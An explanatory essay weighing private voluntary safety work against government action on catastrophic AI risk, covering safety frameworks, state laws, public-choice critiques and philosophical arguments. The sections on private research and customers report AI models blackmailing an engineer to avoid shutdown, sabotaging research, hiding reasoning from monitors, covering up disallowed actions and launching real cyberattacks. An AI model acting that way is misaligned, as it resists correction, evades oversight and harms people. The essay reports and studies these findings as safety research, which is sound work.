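# Private voluntary safety efforts or government action to reduce catastrophic AI risk

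## The two routes and the tools each one has

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many researchers, officials and executives at these companies think that such models could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about who should prevent it. One route is for developers, researchers, industry groups and donors to reduce the danger voluntarily. The other is through government, which can write rules, punish those who break them and spend public money. Effort and money are limited, so anyone who takes the danger seriously has to decide how to divide them between the two routes.

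### The harms in question

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control, including extinction. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, sets a much lower threshold. Under it, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, limits these incidents to expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. An event could meet this test and still be no larger than a bad industrial accident, so someone can support such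 a law without agreeing that extinction is likely.

Most discussion divides the danger into misuse and misalignment. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), an essay by the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, defines misuse as people using AI as a tool in dangerous ways, and misalignment as AI taking actions of its own at the expense of human interests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines both more narrowly, as harm that goes against the developer's intent. Its examples are a hacker using a model to attack critical infrastructure (misuse) and a model confidently giving answers it knows are wrong, convincingly enough to get past human checkers (misalignment). A developer who deliberately did harm with its own model would fall under neither of the narrow definitions, but Tabarrok's definition of misuse would cover it. The difference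 matters when deciding how far to trust developers with prevention.

Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their plan. These are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. They are much harder for developers to address, the paper says, because fixing them often requires new norms or institutions. Shah and colleagues consider technical solutions insufficient on their own and want effective governance as well, partly to stop competition from eroding safety.

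### Why either route can fail

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. A driver who enters a crowded city centre pays for the fuel but not for the delay to the drivers behind. A developer could spend too little on safety for the same reason, because the most a company can lose is everything it owns, while the victims of a catastrophe could lose far more.

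Government intervention can also leave things worse than the problem it was meant to solve, which is called government failure. For example, a council might put speed bumps on a main road, and drivers avoiding them might cut past a primary school and cause more injuries than the bumps prevent. Public choice, the study of politics that assumes officials and voters respond to their own incentives as firms do, offers one explanation for such results. A mayor who faces an election next year has more reason to resurface a busy road than to replace a water main that may burst in fifteen years. Tabarrok applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that governments are bad at managing both misuse and misalignment.

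Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Taxi owners, for example, might persuade a city to cap the number of licences in the name of passenger safety, which would keep out competitors and keep fares high. Other organised groups can sway a regulator too. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, imagines a regulator of AI models under pressure from groups whose economic interests AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers. It predicts that an agency set up to oversee models would gradually come to regulate how people use AI in general.

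### What private actors can do

Technical safety research is the most direct of the private tools. Shah and colleagues describe countering misuse by testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. They plan two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to supervise training well enough that the model does not pursue the wrong goals. The second, in case the first fails, is to limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as a company might do with an employee it does not trust.

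A safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), the companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

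Voluntary commitments are public promises about safety that no law compels a company to make or keep. *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, written by the Center for AI Safety just after the Seoul summit, argued that companies can violate such promises without serious repercussions. A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries called this an oversimplification. The reader wrote that a company that breaks its word looks untrustworthy to its staff and the public, and may face claims of deceptive advertising or of misleading its shareholders. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they have built them. These deterrents are real, but a company may still break its promise if it expects enough profit from doing so.

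Industry bodies let rivals agree on safety practices. The main one among frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Philanthropists pay for work outside the companies, including at nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Developers can also limit a risky model to vetted users or approved purposes. These limits cost them sales and stop working once somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

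### How an if-then commitment works

Most safety frameworks centre on if-then commitments. A developer promises that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, it will delay release or further development until specified safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the underlying ideas, explained how these commitments work in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute for international affairs.

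Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that can coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He calls this dangerous ability a tripwire. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggests that a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent.

If a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model. In practice, this probably means pausing development as models approach the tripwire.

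It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire, because nobody can responsibly run the decisive experiment, which would ask novices to make and release a weapon and compare those who had the model with those who didn't. Testers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. The questions are much easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably a long way from the tripwire, provided the testers tried hard to draw out its best performance, but a model that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with safeguards taking effect while the ability still seems some way off.

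Several companies did something like this in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A year earlier, Karnofsky had written that even the best models did not seem close to the tripwire. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a reassuring score is weaker evidence than it was when he wrote.

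Such a commitment appeals partly because people can support it without agreeing on how near the danger is. Those who expect the ability soon get safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever appear expect little expense beyond the tests. The weak point is competition. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments include an escape clause, which lets a developer stop complying if a rival outside the scheme is close to building a more capable model. With that clause, the commitment's value depends on how the least careful serious competitor behaves. He did not think voluntary commitments alone were likely to keep risks low. He hoped that companies would learn which tests and safeguards are practical, and that regulators would then write those into law.

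### What governments can do

Disclosure duties are the lightest of the public tools. They require developers to publish their safety policies or report accidents. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted such laws by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law is the RAISE Act. The State Senate announced its first signing in *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), and the governor signed a final version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

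Audits go further, because an outsider checks whether the developer's disclosures are true. Licensing forbids a company to train or release certain models without permission. Liability lets injured people sue, which makes the developer bear some of the external cost, though only after the harm and only up to what it can pay. Export controls keep advanced chips out of particular countries. The Center for AI Safety also proposes legal duties for chip designers, manufacturers and cloud providers, arguing that computing power is scarce and necessary for building AI. Treaties extend rules across borders. Governments can also do research and testing themselves. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements for early access to several developers' models, according to the accounting firm EY.

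These tools vary widely in reach. In the discussion under Tabarrok's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a minimal and a maximal proposal. The minimal one would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. The maximal one would allow research on human-level AI only within a single United Nations project, with member nations voting on each major training run.

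The routes overlap. In 2023, government officials arranged promises from seven companies, but no law enforced them (reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. The code of practice in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme and creates no licensing requirement. One way to tell which route a measure belongs to is to ask what happens to a company that declines.

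| Date | Step | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven companies make eight voluntary promises on testing, security and openness. | AGORA |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks. | AGORA |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | The Commission receives the final text of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act. | European Commission |
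| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 | California enacts disclosure and incident-reporting duties for frontier developers. | AGORA |
| 19 December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | The governor signs the act, and signs its final version on 27 March 2026. | New York State Senate; Davis Polk |
| 2 June 2026 | US executive order | The president orders a voluntary framework for up to 30 days' early government access to certain models. | White House |

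### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue about the two routes often conflate three claims: that private work reduces the risk, that government action increases it, and that only private work is therefore worth doing.

Few people dispute that private work helps. Even the Center for AI Safety, under the headline "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient", calls company safety policies useful as one layer of defence. But the usefulness of private work is not evidence for or against government action.

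Whether government action does harm depends on the action. In a comment under Tabarrok's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo warned that the regulation some people want could cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments might be worse than companies at aligning AI. Kokotajlo asked which actual proposals would do this, and said he favoured targeted rules over more regulation in general. Ngo's worry is a serious objection to a world monopoly on AI research, but a much weaker one to a duty to report accidents.

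The claim that only private work is worth doing holds only if every public tool does more harm than good, or if the same money and effort always achieve more when spent privately. A donor could believe the latter about a particular grant and still welcome a good law. The claim also overlooks the connection between the two routes. Shah and colleagues point out that methods for training models towards a chosen target would give regulators something they could require. If so, some of the value of private research depends on having a regulator to use it.

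Tabarrok's own position was narrower than his title suggests. A commenter asked why anyone who distrusts governments for thinking only about the next election should trust firms focused on quarterly profit. Tabarrok replied that firms are better than governments at taking long-run costs into account, but granted that firms' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways". He said the question is whether government can be relied on to improve those incentives.

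The weakness of voluntary promises does not show that law will work. Kokotajlo accepted that regulation often goes badly but argued that the world is in more danger without it. That argument compares two risks, so it needs an estimate of both.

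## The case for relying on private work alone

Hardly anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously has written that private prevention is the only kind worth doing. The closest is *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), an essay from a little-known blog with libertarian-anarchist views. It calls for market-driven, open-source research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and voluntary community norms instead of top-down coercion. It also proposes prediction markets and liability insurance to give developers a financial reason to be careful. But liability insurance is worth buying only if a court can make the developer pay, so even this proposal relies partly on the state.

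Better-known writers stop short of this claim. Tabarrok concedes that firms' incentives are flawed and that competition may push AI progress too fast. *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in Hyperdimensional, opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", but not all of it. The fullest argument for markets as a safeguard is The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, an opinion piece from about December 2025. It supports keeping the civil courts, existing law on fraud and privacy, and government action against AI used as a weapon of war. It also denies that AI will destroy us, so it offers little to readers who fear that AI might.

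Anyone defending the private-only view therefore has to piece it together from these writers. The strongest version is roughly that developers understand their models better than any official and can change them within weeks, and that customers, staff and investors punish careless developers. Defenders could add that a company can drop a safety idea that turns out badly without affecting anyone else, whereas a bad law binds every developer until a legislature repeals it. They could also argue that owners care about the distant future because it affects what their company is worth today, while officials leave office. If all of this is right, a donor or researcher gains nothing by helping to write laws.

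The case for relying on private work alone needs evidence that private actors can do the state's job, as well as evidence of government's faults. A commenter under *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another essay that comes close to the private-only view, pointed out that regulatory capture worries people only because they trust the firms less than they trust the government. Proof that firms capture regulators would not show that anyone else could do the state's job.

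### Knowledge, speed and the freedom to change course

Developers often find problems before anyone else could. In 2025 Anthropic assessed the alignment of its Claude 4 models while still training them, which it had not done with earlier models. Among other faults, the models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models from other companies did the same. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worked out the probable cause and changed its safety training, and that its models behaved substantially better from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. This took months, whereas New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after the governor first signed it.

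This work required access to the models' training, so an outside body could not easily have done it. But a regulator can forbid the release of a model that fails a test without knowing how to retrain it. The developers' knowledge is a good reason to leave the research to them, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk others should bear.

The freedom to drop an idea has also been useful. Anthropic first tried to fix the blackmail problem by training models on scenarios much like the test. It used this method on only two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, because other methods worked better. Its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had long aimed to understand their mechanisms fully. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team moved towards work likely to help with safety within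 about 18 months. If a law had required every developer to pursue full understanding, changing course would have required amending the law.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* adds that there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as there are theorists, so a legislature that picks one will probably pick badly. This seems right, and it is a strong argument against writing particular research methods into law. But companies that are free to drop safeguards that don't work can also drop effective ones because they cost too much.

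### Customers as regulators

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central body can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that prices and reputations coordinate people better than officials could. A writer in The Daily Economy applies this to AI. Users send billions of queries and millions of corrections, and a company whose product misleads or harms people has to fix it or lose customers. In the writer's example, a teenager becomes obsessed with an AI character and suffers for it. The public outcry is immediate, other users decide whether to stay, and the company "must respond or perish". The writer calls this regulation by consent and thinks no oversight board could match the amount of information behind it.

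This is a plausible account of how companies improve ordinary products. It holds when harms are frequent enough to learn from, small enough to survive, and visible to customers who can switch to a competitor. A catastrophe may have none of these features. Someone who uses a model to help make a pathogen has no reason to switch, and most of the victims may never have used the product.

The Daily Economy's writer also claims that AI's errors "become visible instantly", but Lindsey's account of current models suggests otherwise. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.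 Lindsey also mentions that AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. If developers with full access to a model struggle to detect such behaviour, their customers are unlikely to notice it.

Hayek's premise also fits frontier AI poorly. Knowledge of an unreleased model's dangers is concentrated in a few companies rather than scattered among millions of users. Staff can react to what they see in internal tests, and some resign over it, but investors mostly depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

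### The farmer and the shareholder

In a reply to the commenter cousin_it, who had brought up quarterly profit, Tabarrok used the example of a retiring farmer to support the claim that firms weigh long-run costs better than governments do. The farmer has a reason to look after the soil even in the last season, when somebody else will have to live with the result, because a buyer would pay less for exhausted land. An elected official near a term limit has no such reason, because officials cannot sell their offices.

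An example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the farm earns $100,000 a year and buyers want a 5 percent return, so it is worth about $2 million. If the farmer earns an extra $50,000 this year by ruining the soil, and this cuts later earnings to $60,000 a year, the farm's value falls by $800,000, to $1.2 million.

Investors can look beyond quarterly profit. Those who fund a company through years of losses do so for profits they expect much later, and a share price can fall today because of something that may happen in ten years. Some managers do chase the next quarter's results, but a company's owners have a reason to stop them.

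The comparison with officials is less convincing. Cousin_it replied that it "proves too much": if representatives followed only their own interests, they would all obey the highest bidder once elected, and democracy would be pointless. Democracy works to the extent that representatives act for voters, whose interests continue after the term ends. Another commenter, Seth Herd, pointed out that officials have children and grandchildren, and might change their attitude once they understood the danger. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, a catastrophe could also happen while today's officials are still in office.

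The farmer example also depends on conditions that AI may not meet. Buyers can test soil, but they cannot easily test how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried. The damage in the example falls on the farm itself, so it lowers the farm's sale price. Harm to others, such as a neighbour's poisoned well, may not affect that price unless the neighbour can sue.

Extinction is an even harder case because nobody would be left to own anything. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and rushing out a new model would raise this to $150 billion but carry a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected value of the shares would then be 90 percent of $150 billion, or $135 billion, so the company should go ahead if only asset values matter. By that standard, it should accept any chance of extinction below one in three. The share price reflects the catastrophe only as the loss of the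 shares. Traders wouldn't correct a price that ignored the danger either, since someone who bet on extinction and was right could never collect.

The fear of death may restrain owners and executives more than any share price does, but officials share that fear, so it gives no reason to prefer one group to the other. Asset values are better at discouraging harms that would ruin a company without killing its owners.

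### What private research has produced

The best evidence for relying on private work is what it has produced, including two projects from 2026. One protects ordinary software from attack. Programmers often look for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A program that passes may still fail on an input nobody tried. A formal proof covers every input within its scope, and a computer can check each step, but such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

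Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). The guarantees apply only to 239 particular test programs, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a simplified model of one kind of processor running Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A library could still fail when another program uses it in a way the tests don't cover.

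Even so, this is private work at its best. It makes software safer for people who have never paid Anthropic anything, and Anthropic does it without a law requiring it. It helps mainly against hacking and hardly at all against biological weapons. AI companies also helped to create the need for it, as Anthropic partly acknowledges when it writes that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs.

The other project, *Teaching Claude Why*, deals with misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues tested which kinds of training would stop the blackmail and similar behaviour. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of text and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

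| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

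Showing the model the reasons for good behaviour helped far more than showing it the behaviour alone, which helped only a little. The advice in the last row, where the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks it through, worked as well as 28 times as much text about the tests themselves. The model trained on this advice also did best in a broader automated audit. In a separate experiment, a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent after the researchers trained it on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

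Training directly on the test scenarios improved the model's score on those scenarios but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. A developer under pressure to show good results could train a model this way without meaning to deceive anyone.

AI systems can now do some of this research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten faults had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure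 their progress. Chen and colleagues note that automation is riskier where success is hard to measure, because human judges may miss the agents' mistakes.

However, Lindsey, who works at the same company as Kutasov, wrote seven months later that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In that December 2026 statement, Lindsey said that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the May experiments used older models and showed that a carefully chosen kind of training carried over to some new situations, not that training usually does so. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have since launched cyberattacks on real people and systems.

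Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had made a similar distinction a year earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). Hubinger thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Private research has reduced known faults in existing models, sometimes dramatically, but nobody has yet shown that it will be enough for much more capable ones. The private-only view also needs other developers to adopt what Anthropic has learned, and although they can use the methods it publishes, nothing requires them to.

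### Private efforts that helped to start the race

Private safety work can also backfire. The best-known example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was the first organised group to warn that AI much smarter than humans would probably arrive one day and might be hard to control. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recount in a 2025 book that MIRI held a conference where it introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who went on to found DeepMind, to their first major funder. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Yudkowsky and Soares write that MIRI now regards such effects with ambivalence or regret.

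It is hard to say how much difference this made. Hassabis and Legg might have found another funder, and a founder's compliment does not prove causation. Things might also have been worse if the first leading developers had never heard of MIRI's concerns. But the episode weakens the claim that private experiments are easy to reverse, because MIRI could not close DeepMind or OpenAI after it changed its mind.

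Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much of today's alignment research, however well meant, speeds progress towards dangerous capabilities. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligent AI would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI escapes control. One reply is that companies are racing ahead anyway, and alignment research at least improves the odds that the result is friendly to humans. Which side is right depends on how much faster the race goes because models are better behaved, which nobody has measured.

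### The argument from the doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne have turned this worry into a formal argument against safety measures in general. In *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), they ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. She is better off without it, because a fall from four feet would break a few bones and a fall from much higher would kill her.

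Cappelen and colleagues think that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they postpone it.
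4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

They discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Showing that safety measures make disasters rarer is not enough, because a rarer disaster comes later and is therefore larger. Those who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Holists object to judging a policy by the first failure alone. A serious early failure might teach people something, for instance, or AI might do enough good beforehand to outweigh the harm.

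Cappelen and colleagues reply mainly by raising three difficulties. First, safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and off switches, and there is a limit to how reliable these can become. Second, near-perfect safety requires very precise control, while careless use of great power is enough to cause damage. Third, if AI's ability to protect people and its ability to harm them grow together, chance will sometimes put the ability to harm ahead, and the later this happens, the worse the results will be. They do not, however, object to ordinary measures such as developing an antiviral against a known threat. They also accept that handles fixed to the rock face could be a great idea, because the climber could grab them on the way down.

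Dropping the first premise's claim of certainty weakens the argument less than one might expect. Suppose a failure now would kill 10,000 people, while a later one would kill all eight billion. If we judge by expected deaths in the first failure, safety measures would be worth having only if they brought the chance of the later one below 1 in 800,000.

But that calculation assumes that developers would stop after the small disaster. If they carry on, refusing to make AI safer allows the small disaster without preventing the large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and somebody can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but is plainly right. They reply that AI may be different, because an early disaster could lead people to take more care, and they accept that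 the overall effect is complicated.

So far, lesser failures have not stopped companies from building more capable models. They continued even after the cyberattacks Lindsey mentions led to investigations. Similarly, a LessWrong reader commenting on *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* noted that people seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising method of alignment. If so, withholding safety work does not keep AI from becoming more powerful, and the paper's third premise is doubtful. Another reader objected that the paper overlooks the main safety measure that people like Yudkowsky propose, which is to stop building more capable AI.

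The argument offers little support for relying on private work alone. It applies directly to private safety research, since a better-behaved model is easier to sell and attracts more funding. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that, if the argument is sound, policy consequences could include a ban on certain kinds of AI research or restrictions on hardware. Two of them later wrote *AI Survival Stories* with Simon Goldstein, and the three have proposed using AI accidents as warning shots to win support for a lasting ban. A company that stops its own research can't stop its competitors'. Daniel Kokotajlo made the same point in a comment on Tabarrok's essay, saying that most people who want a pause want one that applies to all the leading developers.

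## The case that government action would make things worse

Only a government could force every developer in a country to pause, and a worldwide pause would take many governments acting together. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, posted on 22 April 2024, Tabarrok argues that people who fear a catastrophe should not want governments to have this kind of control. He grants that AI companies put the world at risk, but he takes a public-choice view of government and so expects officials to increase the worst dangers and hold back the benefits.

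### Borders and elections

Most of the harm from human extinction would fall on foreigners and people not yet born, who won't vote in the next election. Tabarrok therefore expects officials to ignore that harm. He points to public debt, which leaves large bills to future generations, and to climate change, where governments subsidise fossil fuels and neglect remedies such as a carbon tax. He also thought no government would consider rules against misalignment.

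That last claim held for only seventeen months, until California enacted SB 53, which covers a model's escape from its developer's control. In the month Tabarrok's post appeared, the US commerce secretary also announced that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano would take a senior post at the government's AI safety institute. That is hard to explain if officials care only about the next election.

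A well-informed American government that cared only about its own citizens would spend a great deal to cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 340,000 American lives in expectation, not counting foreigners or future generations. If the government did nothing, the reason would more likely be that officials did not believe in the danger than that they disregarded foreigners, and advocates can at least try to change officials' minds.

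### Military competition

Tabarrok expects officials to accept long-term global danger in exchange for short-term national advantage, especially in weapons. When he wrote, armies were already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and Israel, and the US military had contracts with Palantir and Anduril, which supply AI for strategy and weapons. Rules for private developers would not stop this military work. If they slowed civilian AI, a larger share of progress would go into weapons, policing and propaganda, and the people doing the work might know or care less about safety. He cites nuclear technology as a precedent, because governments held back nuclear power while racing to build bombs.

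Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the warnings themselves make things worse, because a US government convinced of AI's power would drive the research for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. He says the government has done this with every powerful new technology of the past hundred years, and that it would probably employ the same researchers.

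Landau-Taylor thinks that people who warn of extinction have made this mistake before. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, and months later helped found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether warning people about AI might speed up the research. Both thought it entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

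However, restricting companies and paying for military AI are separate decisions. A government can spend heavily on AI weapons without restricting OpenAI and Anthropic, or restrict both companies without buying more weapons. Armed forces also rely on commercial research for much of the basic science, so a law that slowed the companies would tend to slow military AI too. A commenter under Tabarrok's essay, quetzal_rainbow, wrote that a lack of regulation does not keep governments from working on AI.

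These replies work better against Tabarrok than against Landau-Taylor, who objects to the alarm about extinction as well as to the rules. His claim depends on how much the alarm adds to the interest armies would have in AI anyway. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer 2023), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a US Defense Department request for $1.1 billion for unclassified AI work, 26 percent more than the year before.

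Landau-Taylor may still be right that talk of an all-powerful technology makes governments want more of it. In a discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled that worries about military use had kept most safety advocates away from governments until two or three years earlier. Another thought that government attention could help safety more than capabilities, because the world was spending only about $0.1 billion a year on safety and $200 billion on capabilities. If a government added $10 billion to each, safety spending would grow about a hundredfold and capabilities spending by 5 percent. Safety research would not advance a hundred times faster, since money cannot quickly produce experienced researchers, but the imbalance is large enough that safety could still benefit more.

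### Rules that serve other ends

Small, organised groups often benefit from regulation because they notice what they gain, while everyone else barely notices what they lose. Tabarrok gives the example of a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, where Amy Klobuchar asked about royalties for local news media and Marsha Blackburn asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's statement that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

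Tabarrok considers royalty rules much less dangerous than military robots, though such rules limit what AI can do for people. Blumenthal's question bears more directly on safety, because he took a warning about extinction as support for a different cause. In a later reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tabarrok extended the point to advocates who ask only for specific rules. He argued that they persuade people by making them afraid of AI, and that officials can use the same fear to justify other policies, including nonsensical ones. He added that even a law passed as its supporters wanted may end up serving other interests, as he thinks happened with American environmental law.

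*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells four short stories about how rules could go wrong:

- A safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager makes her work on getting it past a regulator, which objects that the model is bad at recognising people with facial tattoos or piercings.
- A regulator refuses computing power for a harmless interpretability experiment and approves huge training runs by defence contractors, whose requests fit its forms.
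- The United States bans most AI work, which resumes within a few years in countries that care less about safety.
- A licence requirement for large models shuts down open-source developers and leaves the biggest companies with no competition.

The essay offers these as patterns rather than predictions, and it assumes that heavy regulation passes. A duty to report accidents would hardly drive research abroad or create a monopoly. The first story could happen under light rules too, since any compliance work takes time that safety staff could spend looking for real dangers. SB 53 reduces this problem by letting developers write their own safety frameworks, but that also allows them to write weak ones.

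Daniel Kokotajlo shares much of this worry. He recalled telling Richard Ngo that regulatory capture was the most likely scenario, and that this made him question whether their work was helping. The policies favoured in 2024 combined model tests with safeguards. Kokotajlo feared they would end in a pause that spared the big companies that most needed to pause, and he says this disillusionment was part of why he left OpenAI.

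His answer is to choose rules that are hard to manipulate. Developers would have to disclose what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for believing that their AI has the goals they intended, so everyone could see if those reasons were poor. A complete pause appeals to him partly because it is simpler than other proposals, and so harder to capture.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) also supports rules aimed at catastrophic risk, though he is sceptical of AI regulation overall. He is puzzled by writers who share this view but oppose the actual bills. They may have good objections to each bill, but any law that has been through a legislature will look worse than an imaginary one.

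### Worse engineers, or permanent rulers

Ngo's warning about totalitarianism and governments' skill at alignment was aimed at the kind of stronger measures favoured by people who put the chance of doom above 80 percent. He also repeated advice from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. If the pessimists are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so their choices matter most if they are wrong. In that case, a drastic intervention could ruin a situation that would otherwise have turned out well.

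Kokotajlo replied that the same reasoning would rule out surgery on a patient who seems likely to die without it. This is a fair answer to a general rule against risky remedies, but surgeons usually know how often an operation succeeds, and nobody has a comparable track record for regulating advanced AI.

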